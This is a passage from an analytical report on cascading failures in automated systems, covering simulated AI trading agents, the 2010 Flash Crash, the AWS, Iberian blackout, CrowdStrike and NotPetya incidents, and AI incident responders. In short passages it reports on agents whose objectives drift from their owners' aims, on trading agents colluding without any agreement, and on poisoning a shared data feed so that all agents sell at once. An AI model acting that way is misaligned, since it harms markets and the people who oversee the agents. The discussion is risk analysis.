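*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies loop gain to AI systems that manage people's savings. In the model, each client has an agent that forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the risk daily and trades. The agents run on a few foundation models, the large AI models on which many companies build their products.

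Kohli estimates that millions of clients provide only about two independent opinions. In September 2026, one company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. At the measured market shares, the probability that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider is about 0.66. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in an agent's views is personal to the client, and that 48% of the rest is common to all the providers' models. The average correlation between two clients' views is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49. With very many clients, the effective number of independent opinions is 1 divided by this correlation, or about 2.0. It would rise only to 3.5 even if every client used a different provider.

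The 48% comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, in which Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value, and compared the remainders. Averaging the remainders across more models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model. The remainders of more capable models agreed more closely. This agreement does no harm when the models share accurate information. In a simulated market, language models kept prices closer to true value than random traders did, until the researchers gave all the models the same false commentary.

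Agents can also act together without sharing views. In Kohli's model, half the agents sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after losing 15%. These rules protect each client, but they can make many agents sell at once. If selling lowers prices in proportion to the amount sold, an initial fall is multiplied by 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the loop gain. The multiplier is 1.25 when κ is 0.2, 2 when it is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. The gain rises with the share of the market that the agents manage, the fraction that follow the rule, how much they sell for each drop in price, and how far each sale moves the price.

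The full simulation uses 8,312 days of returns from 20 large American companies and a more realistic rule in which selling four times as much moves the price only about twice as far. Each extra sale therefore moves the price less as selling builds up, and cascades tend to limit themselves. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trading lowered the market by at least 0.62% if they managed 1% of it, 1.41% if they managed 5%, and 2.16% if they managed 15%.

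Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing a tenth of the market. These shares fell by 39.7% in the actual 2020 crash, and the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 crisis slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought again before prices hit bottom.

The loop gain was small. Even in Kohli's harsher version, in which price falls were proportional to sales, every agent followed the risk rules, and agents managed 20% of the market, the estimated gain was only 0.06. This suggests that most of the damage came from agents responding to the same signal at the same time, and much less from sales that triggered more sales.

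The effects of the remedies support the same conclusion. The table shows how the remedies change the worst 1% of five-day losses when agents manage 5% of the market.

| Remedy in Kohli's model | Change in tail losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | +0.2% (±5) |
| Large random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading on days of heavy flow | −35% |
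| Risk rules that differ from client to client | −52% |
| Spread trades, capped trading and varied rules together | −63% |

Increasing the number of providers made no measurable difference because agents with differing views mostly move money from one company's shares to another's. A market-wide fall requires agents to move out of shares altogether, which the risk rules make them do. The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients.

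These results qualify the argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) that a shared model is a danger investors cannot diversify away. An attacker who poisoned a common data feed could make every agent sell at once, and could wait until the market was already under stress. Kohli agrees that concentration matters when an attacker targets one provider. Corrupting the views of the dominant provider's agents lowered the simulated market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for one of ten equal providers. But in that case an attacker plans the disaster. In an ordinary panic with no attacker, the risk rules matter more than the number of providers.

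Kohli calibrated the model to market data, but there are no large-scale data yet on how real AI agents trade. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The model also leaves out bonds and credit, and represents all other investors by a formula for how prices respond to sales. The results depend heavily on that formula. When Kohli let each sale move prices up to three times as far in volatile markets, as if other buyers had withdrawn, one of three simulated economies collapsed, though all three survived with the combined remedy.

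### Saturation, intervention and repair

The growth formulas leave out the size of the population at risk, which often determines how bad the harm can get. Thirty doublings are enough to reach 800 million people, but only if that many are exposed. A fault in one company's software stops at that company's customers unless other systems depend on them. Whether a cascade becomes a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how widely people share the same software, suppliers and power lines. A branching ratio measured inside one utility or market is little evidence of how widely they are shared.

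Most of the models also leave out people who notice the trouble and change the rules. Somebody eventually reset the price of Eisen's book, and the owners of real AI agents could switch them off during a panic. Intervening could bring the loop gain below 1 partway through a cascade, or it could make matters worse, as it did at Three Mile Island.

*Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and Stanley, 2015) adds repair to the model of paired networks. During the cascade, engineers repair each failed node next to the main cluster with a fixed probability. For a given amount of initial damage, the networks recover completely if this probability is above a critical value and collapse abruptly if it is below. If the initial damage is severe enough, repair cannot prevent the collapse. So a small difference in repair speed could decide whether the damage is temporary, even though no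 agent is opposing the repairs.

Assuming a fixed probability of repair is reasonable for a price, because a seller can correct it as often as necessary. The assumption is too optimistic for the unplanned blackout, where repairs draw on a small shared stock of transformers that would run out after the first few quick repairs.

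## Evidence from automated markets

Financial markets can recover from a cascade because prices that fall a long way can rise again. They also provide some of the best records of cascades, because an exchange logs the time of each trade and the accounts on both sides. One of the most closely studied cases is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, automated selling spread through the American futures and stock markets in a few minutes, and within half an hour most prices were back near where they had started.

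### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The market was already weak that day because investors feared that a European government would default on its debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had fallen about 2.5%. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. Traders' standing orders to buy E-minis fell from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the trade publication FOW's summary of the official report.

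At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company's earlier sale of this size took five hours, and people placed some of the orders by hand. This time a program did all of it in about 20 minutes. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

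A program that ties its sales to trading volume also responds to resales, although the rule seems prudent because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. If a trader buys a contract from the fund and sells it to a second trader, who sells it to a third, the exchange records three trades. The fund has sold only one contract, and perhaps nobody wants to keep it, but the program still sells more in the next minute. If each contract it sold changed hands about 11 times within a minute, the program would sell about one more contract to match 9% of those trades. The loop gain would then be about 1, and the selling would sustain itself without any new sellers.

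For several minutes, other traders bought the contracts being sold. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and never hold much for long, built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis as they became cheap compared with the shares in the index, and sold shares. This spread the fall to the stock market.

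Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts, competing with the fund for buyers. The E-mini's price fell about 3% in those minutes. Volume rose, and the fund's program sold faster.

The most intense phase began at 2:45:13. For 14 seconds the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half the market's volume, and finished with only about 200 more than they started with. The price dropped another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning.

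At that moment the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the software does this when a chain of automatic orders is about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders can place, change and withdraw orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets the reopening price, as it does at the start of each day. After trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

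The fund's program continued until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes afterwards, nearly three times as fast, while the price was rising. The size of the order therefore can't explain the fall by itself, and the number of willing buyers mattered at least as much.

### Shares that sold for a penny

The five-second pause applied to E-minis but not to shares, and the worst of the stock market disruption came afterwards. As prices plunged, some trading firms' systems shut down automatically. Their staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms offered less attractive prices, some switched to trading by hand and could manage only a few shares, and others stopped bidding.

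Each firm had good reasons to stop trading, but so many stopped together that some shares had no serious buyers left. The only remaining quotes were stub quotes, which market makers post at absurd prices because they must always quote something. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Many small investors had tried to limit their losses with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. With almost no buyers, these orders pushed prices down further.

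Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled those trades after the market closed but let the rest stand, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold at half price had to bear the loss. Such cases were rare, as more than 98% of the shares traded were sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

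When the exchange stopped all E-mini trading at once, buyers had time to return. But individual firms that stopped trading shares left those who still had to sell with fewer buyers.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to know whether fast traders had behaved unusually during the crash. They had records of every E-mini transaction in regular hours from 3 to 6 May, including the buyer's and seller's account numbers. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so they could track each account's trades across the whole market.

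The researchers classified accounts by their trading in the three days before the crash. They labelled an account an intermediary if it never built up a large position in one direction and its holdings kept returning to their usual level. They divided the intermediaries into High Frequency Traders, which took part in far more of the trading, and Market Makers. Each account kept its label on 6 May whatever it did that day. If the researchers had also required small holdings during the crash, they would have excluded any trader that abandoned its usual habits, which was the behaviour they wanted to detect.

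The researchers then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. Market Makers tended to buy when the price fell and sell when it rose, but this relationship changed during the crash. High Frequency Traders tended to buy in the same seconds as the price rose. In the three days before the crash, when they bought more than they sold in one second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher for 20 seconds. This fits a theory that the fastest traders accept offers that slower traders haven't had time to update. High Frequency Traders kept the same pattern as prices collapsed.

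Studying these programs on an ordinary day would have shown the same pattern of trading that became part of a crash on 6 May. The danger came from the situation in which they were trading. The intermediaries' combined net holdings stayed below 6,000 contracts on all four days, so they could not have absorbed the fund's order to sell 75,000.

Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by the economists Huang and Wang in which intermediaries hold only enough capacity for ordinary imbalances between buyers and sellers, because being ready to trade at every moment costs money. A sudden excess of sellers then pushes the price down until it is low enough to attract other buyers, so a market in this model can crash without any bad news.

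The researchers combined accounts into groups for confidentiality, so a few firms could have changed their behavior without altering the overall pattern. The finding also applies only to E-minis. In the stock market, some high-frequency traders withdrew, as FOW reports.

### The dispute over the cause

The two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, concluded that the fund's order was the main trigger. CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected that the order was an ordinary hedge and a small part of the day's trading. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders to sell immediately at whatever price buyers were offering. If so, the program waited for buyers to accept its price, which would have put less pressure on the market.

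Kirilenko and colleagues contrast this with Menkveld and Yueshen's finding that about half the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that the usual link between E-minis and a large fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, which would have left the E-mini with fewer buyers from other markets. By Easley, Lopez and O'Hara's measure, anyone offering to trade in the hours before the crash ran an unusually high risk of dealing with someone better informed. This suggests that the market was fragile before the fund began to sell.

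The official report and the research by Kirilenko and colleagues are not independent, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of that research, and all four researchers had worked for the futures regulator as employees or contractors. The transaction data are strong evidence of who traded and when, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without the fund's order.

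In 2015, American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash of 6 May 2010. He had used a program to display large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would expect prices to fall. He pleaded guilty the following year. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed, since he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest fall. Sarao deceived people on purpose, so the crash involved some deliberate wrongdoing. But he made his money from small price movements, and prosecutors did not accuse him of planning the crash.

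### Three later episodes

The Flash Crash was not unique. The table compares it with three later episodes, which also moved too quickly for ordinary human correction.

| Episode | Size | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | E-mini fell 5% in under five minutes | About 36 minutes, including the recovery | A five-second halt, after which buyers returned |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | One firm lost over $460 million | About 45 minutes | Staff shut down the faulty software |
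| US Treasury market, 15 October 2014 | The ten-year interest rate fell 0.16 percentage points and rose again | 12 minutes | Prices reversed while trading continued |
| Crypto liquidations, 10 October 2025 | Exchanges forcibly closed over $19 billion of positions | Less than a day, with most of it in a few hours | The most indebted traders had little left to sell |

Knight Capital traded shares on behalf of brokers. Its engineers installed new software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, an old program started up and kept sending orders because it had no working check on whether they had already been filled. As at Three Mile Island, the first attempt to fix the problem made it worse. The engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program there too. Knight survived the week only because investors rescued it. This was more a malfunction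 inside one company than a cascade.

Official investigators found no single cause for the episode in the Treasury market, where investors trade the US government's debt. Treasury prices recovered without a halt, so the E-mini might also have recovered in 2010 without the five-second pause, although perhaps after a deeper fall.

The crypto episode began when President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed to buy digital currencies, and when prices fell far enough, the exchanges' software sold these traders' holdings to cover the loans. The sales lowered prices further, which led the software to sell more borrowers' holdings. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000 and was still well below $122,000 at the end of the year. Even a full recovery would not have helped traders whose holdings had already been sold.

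### Why prices recovered

The Flash Crash is good evidence that ordinary programs can produce a sudden collapse that nobody wants. But it stopped within minutes and most prices recovered within the hour, which is evidence that such collapses don't do lasting harm. How far either lesson applies outside finance depends on what made the recovery possible.

One reason is that trading can stop without doing much harm. An investor who can't sell for five seconds, or even for a day, still owns the same shares. An aircraft can't pause in mid-flight, and a power grid can't pause either, because generators have to match demand from moment to moment.

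Exchanges can also cancel trades, because a trade changes only a record of who owns what. People can sometimes undo other kinds of damage, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup, but they cannot undo a factory explosion or the spread of an infection.

Finally, buyers outside the cascade had money and a reason to spend it, because the companies in the index were worth about as much at 2:46 as at 2:30 and their shares were now a bargain. When losses are real, as with the bad mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis, buyers may look more closely and stay away. In the unplanned blackout, spare transformers serve the same function as the outside buyers, but there are only a few of them.

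The timing of the crash also limited the damage, because prices had more than an hour to recover before the stock market closed at 4:00. If the fund had started selling at 3:46 instead of 2:32, shares might have closed near their lowest point. Funds would then have valued their holdings at those prices, and lenders could have demanded more collateral from borrowers whose finances were sound.

None of these market failures did harm on the scale of the invented blackouts. The losses were financial, and a financial crash would have to disrupt something people need, such as wages or food supplies, to kill large numbers of them. That usually takes long enough for governments to respond. Markets therefore show how quickly automated systems can fail together, but they are weak evidence about how much harm such a failure could do where nobody can halt or reverse it.

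### Circuit breakers

After the crash, regulators added automatic halts for individual shares. American stock markets already had circuit breakers that stopped all trading after a very large fall, but none operated on 6 May. From 10 June 2010, trading in any S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The regulators extended the rule to about a thousand large companies in September. They later adopted a rule that blocked trades outside a set price range while letting other trades continue.

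A halt can also cause the selling it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on the first day. Three days later it closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. The thresholds were public, so traders could tell when a halt was near, and many observers blamed those who hurried to sell before it.

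The E-mini pause may therefore have worked partly because it was unexpected. Most traders on 6 May had probably not planned around a five-second halt. Software that models its surroundings could routinely plan around one without any hostile intention. It would only need to predict that selling will be impossible a minute from now.

### What central bankers said about AI traders in 2026

The fund's program followed a single fixed rule. Central bankers now have to consider trading software that can choose its own strategy. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026 that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). If AI agents responded in similar ways to the same trigger, they could make a volatile market more volatile.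 The danger would grow if their objectives drifted from what their owners or the public wanted.

Agents can respond similarly without being misaligned. In Kohli's model of AI-managed savings, most of the damage came from agents that followed sensible rules and reacted to the same signal. Breeden's separate concern about drifting objectives is closer to the usual worry about AI with the wrong goals. A regulator would have to look inside each agent for that drift, but could detect similar responses only by observing many agents together.

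Breeden suggested several precautions. Supervisors could test whether markets that rely on AI agents can withstand stress, or ask whether the agents' objectives could take account of public policy. They might also need a circuit breaker or kill switch that limits or stops trading across a market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The Bank is working with other central banks on simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

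Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does, and said that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be necessary. Seers, writing for Reuters in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. Breeden was more immediately worried about AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks than about trading, and an attack on a bank normally has a person behind it.

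In *Monsters in the deep?* (May 2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, explored two ways in which firms that use AI models could threaten financial stability. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, the journalist Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as a possible future risk.

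At a workshop on quantitative finance on 11 November 2026, Hall warned that agents that trade for themselves could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. That supply failed on 6 May 2010. Collusion would be new, and it might not require any agreement between the agents. Programs that learn from their profits could each learn that undercutting the others reduces those profits, and they would then act somewhat like a single planner even though nobody had formed a plan.

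The Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject later that month, saying that agents could speed up movements of deposits as well as investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent was working as intended (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Faster withdrawals could matter more than another flash crash because a share price can recover in minutes, while a bank that has to sell its assets cheaply to repay depositors may fail unless a central bank lends it money in time.

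The committee thinks firms have so far made limited use of AI agents in the most important financial functions. In an October survey by the Bank and another British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so they don't measure how much trading the agents do.

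The committee also asked who is responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it was acting for and what it had permission to do. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades in an evening partly because they knew which accounts had made them. Cancelling trades would be harder if agents had already spent the proceeds elsewhere.

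## Evidence from software and power-grid failures

Failures in power grids and large computer systems are a better guide than market failures to the damage a cascade does when people have to repair it, because nobody can cancel a power cut the way an exchange cancels a trade. The companies involved often publish post-mortems, which reconstruct a failure step by step. Companies have a reason to play down their own mistakes, so these accounts are more reliable about what happened than about who was to blame.

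### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB, an AWS database, in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to two copies of the same program interfering with each other.

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which works like an address book for the internet. The addresses change as AWS adds machines or machines fail, so a program called the DNS Planner keeps writing new plans, each with an up-to-date list. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. Each Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use. The failure then took four steps:

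1. One Enactor made its check and then ran unusually slowly.
2. The Planner went on producing plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied a much newer one.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans, and deleted the plan that was now in use.

This emptied the database's address record and stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. AWS runs three Enactors so that updates continue if one fails, but this redundancy helped cause the outage, just as zirconium added for safety helped cause the Fermi reactor accident.

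The engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but the outage lasted almost 12 more hours. AWS's virtual machine service, EC2, can start new machines on a physical server only if it holds a lease on that server, which it must renew every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so many leases had lapsed. When the database came back, EC2 tried to renew them all at once. There were so many that attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. This loop continued even though its original cause was gone. The engineers had no procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming requests and began restarting the lease managers, which cleared the queues.

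EC2 then had a backlog of network settings to send to new machines. Load balancers, which distribute traffic, put some of these machines into service before their settings arrived. Health checks on these machines alternately failed and passed, so the software kept removing working machines and putting them back. The repeated changes overloaded the health-check system, which triggered automatic removal of more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers switched off automatic removal, and the working machines returned to service.

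Most services were back to normal by 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after the outage began. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy throughout, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could use those copies. AWS's summary includes no estimate of the cost.

### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, which affected more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published their findings in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

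High voltage can damage equipment, so generators disconnect automatically when the voltage rises too far. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. A power plant that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. If the plant disconnects, the voltage rises, which may make another plant disconnect.

In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but the lines then carried less power, which raises voltage. In the last minute or so, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less of it just as the voltage was rising.

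At 12:32:57, protection at a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost at once by 928 MW across several provinces. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, they collapsed.

Some of the plants should not have disconnected when they did. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found protection systems that disconnected plants below the required voltage, or did so instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the main network was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV), Modern Power Systems reports, and Spain allowed up to 435 kV. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the protection was responding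 to the transformer's lower-voltage side. But even correct settings would have left little or no margin, because the rules required some generators to stay connected only up to 435 kV, the same voltage the network was allowed to reach. A cascade could therefore have started even if every plant had obeyed the rules.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, mostly blamed the generators. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), it said that the disconnection that triggered the blackout was incorrect, that conventional plants had absorbed too little reactive power, and that its own voltage-control equipment had worked properly. The panel also faulted the generators, but it found a problem on the operator's side too. At 12:32, only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected. Staff switched the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest.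 In the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Emergency systems in both countries automatically cut off some customers, as their designers intended. Cutting off customers helps when there is too little generation, but it does not lower a high voltage. The blackout stopped near the French border because protection systems disconnected the lines between Spain and France. France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant shut down, while the rest of Europe was unaffected. Automatic disconnection had spread the failure through Spain because the Spanish grid could not manage without the plants it was losing, but it then contained the failure because the French grid could manage without Spain.

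Engineers restored power by importing electricity from France and Morocco and by using black starts, in which a plant starts up without outside electricity. Several black starts in Spain failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Some generating and distribution companies lost their telephone systems. Portugal's grid was fully restored by 12:22 a.m. and Spain's high-voltage network by about 4:00 a.m.

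Officials reported eight deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected without a blackout (95% interval 28 to 300) on the day it happened and the next two days. They found no clear increase in Portugal. The Spanish increase was no longer clear over a full week, perhaps because some very frail people had died only a few days early. Powell (2025), in *Spain, Portugal count toll from mass blackout*, reported that Spain's main business lobby estimated the cost at €1.6 billion. The European Conservative's *Spain’s Government Downplays Blackout’s True Economic Impact* also cites an estimate of €400 million from CaixaBank Research.

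The hypothetical blackouts, in which 900 million people lose power for six weeks, cause more than a thousand times as many person-hours without electricity as the Iberian blackout, mostly because repairs take longer. The Iberian generators could restart the same day, whereas the hypothetical unplanned blackout destroys transformers that nobody can replace quickly.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Millions of computers can also fail together without any of them affecting the others. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and regularly sends out small files that describe new kinds of attack. According to its *Technical Details* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and corrected it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than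 1% of all Windows machines.

The new file required the software to examine 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never read that position during testing. Releasing the file in stages would have exposed the fault while it affected few customers, but the company had not done so.

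The CrowdStrike outage was a common fault, meaning one defect that reaches many systems from the same source, rather than a cascade. None of the 8.5 million computers crashed because another had crashed, so the branching ratio was zero. Cutting the connections between customers would not have helped, since each received the file directly from CrowdStrike. Staged releases and more varied software help against a common fault, while more slack and looser coupling between the parts help against a cascade.

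The crashes disrupted people who had never used CrowdStrike. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports that nearly 1,100 services at 759 hospitals were disrupted, although more than half of these services were either not clinical or impossible to classify. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), an estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix, covers only the largest American companies and excludes Microsoft.

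Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it but did not fix those that had. According to GeekWire, the repair was to start each affected machine in safe mode and delete the file. The number of machines online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July, ten days later.

### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya was malicious software that copied itself from one computer to the next. The attack began on 27 June 2017. It hit the government and critical infrastructure in Ukraine, then spread uncontrolled to dozens of unrelated companies around the world, according to The Maritime Executive (2020). The victims included the shipping company Maersk and an American health system with about 80 affected medical facilities. The US Department of Justice later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack.

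A Cisco researcher called NotPetya the fastest-spreading malware the company had ever seen. "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone," the researcher told WIRED, as quoted by InsideHook. To spread, the malware needed only a connection to another vulnerable machine. It did not have to model its victims or choose among them.

Two days later, Maersk terminals in the United States, India, Spain and the Netherlands were still struggling to return to normal, Fortune (2017) reported. To rebuild its network, Maersk needed a backup held at its office in Ghana. The internet connection there was too slow to send it and none of the staff had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) recounts this from WIRED's investigation. WIRED's reporter put the worldwide cost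 at $10 billion.

NotPetya's planners apparently meant to attack Ukraine, but the damage spread to other countries. They built and released the software, and the connections between companies determined how far it went. A self-spreading program can therefore do more harm than its makers intend, even if it has no goals of its own.

| Failure | Time to spread | Time to recover | Cost or deaths | What stopped it |
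|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Minutes, then further failures over about seven hours | About 14.5 hours for most services | No estimate from AWS | Engineers repaired the record and restrained the automation |
| Iberian blackout | 27 seconds from the first large disconnection | Up to 16 hours | Eight reported deaths; €0.4–1.6 billion | Protection cut the lines to France |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | Ten days for about 99% of machines | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies | CrowdStrike corrected the file |
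| NotPetya | Too fast for staff to react | More than two days at several ports | About $10 billion | It ran out of vulnerable machines it could reach |

In all four cases, recovery took much longer than the failure took to spread. People did recover, mostly because they still had something to rebuild from, such as working generators or a surviving backup.

So many large computer systems are in use that some weeks will contain several outages by chance. Several failures in one week may therefore not result from a cascade or a common fault.

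### Whether AI operators would help

Engineers disagree about whether AI agents should handle such failures. Boris Tane, who founded a company based on the idea, argues that agents should respond first, fix what they can and call a person only when a problem is truly new. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases. An agent that could search AWS's records in seconds might well have found the empty address record in less than 50 minutes.

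Hochstein worries about an incident that is too complex for the agents to repair, where their attempts make it worse and a person joins only after several have failed. That person must then work out both the original fault and the effects of the agents' actions, perhaps while the agents are still acting. An agent must be complex to handle many kinds of failure, which also makes its behaviour hard for people to predict.

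The AWS outage supports this worry, even though its automation was much simpler than an AI agent. The repeated lease renewals and the removal of working machines were automatic repair attempts, and the engineers made progress by restraining them. An agent might have recognised the problem, or might have added more restarts and retries. Afterwards, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

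The Iberian panel recommended more automation because people had been too slow to switch the shunt reactors, which lower grid voltage. But this automation needs only a simple rule that responds to voltage. An AI agent that took a minute to decide would have been too late, since the grid collapsed within 27 seconds of the first large disconnection. AI operators are therefore more likely to affect the repair, which takes hours, than the spread of the failure.

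Agents meant to repair a system could also fail along with it, as in the models of interdependent networks. AWS's engineers had to restore some of their own tools before they could continue the recovery, and an agent that relied on DynamoDB would have been unavailable too.

Faults in AI agents may be hard to trace. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that different companies often supply the model, the hosting and the safety filters of a single AI system, and that each usually sees only its own part. Agents that choose their tools as they work make the sequence of events even harder to reconstruct.

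AI operators could thus shorten ordinary outages but lengthen the rare severe ones. The average repair time would then fall even as the risk of a catastrophe grew. If thousands of companies relied on the same agent, a mistake in one update could stop repairs at all of them at once, much as CrowdStrike's file disabled its customers' computers.

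## Optimisation that runs away without a plan

Unlike a cascade, a runaway optimisation loop needs only one system. The usual explanation of how a rising score can cause harm is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

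### How a useful measure becomes harmful

Suppose a company uses a program to answer customers' messages and scores it by *n*, the number it answers per hour. The program checks less as it works faster, so a fraction *n*/20 of its answers are wrong. If each right answer does one unit of good and each wrong answer does one unit of harm, the net benefit per hour is *n* − *n*²/10.

| Answers per hour (the score) | Right | Wrong | Net benefit |
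|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 11.25 | −7.5 |

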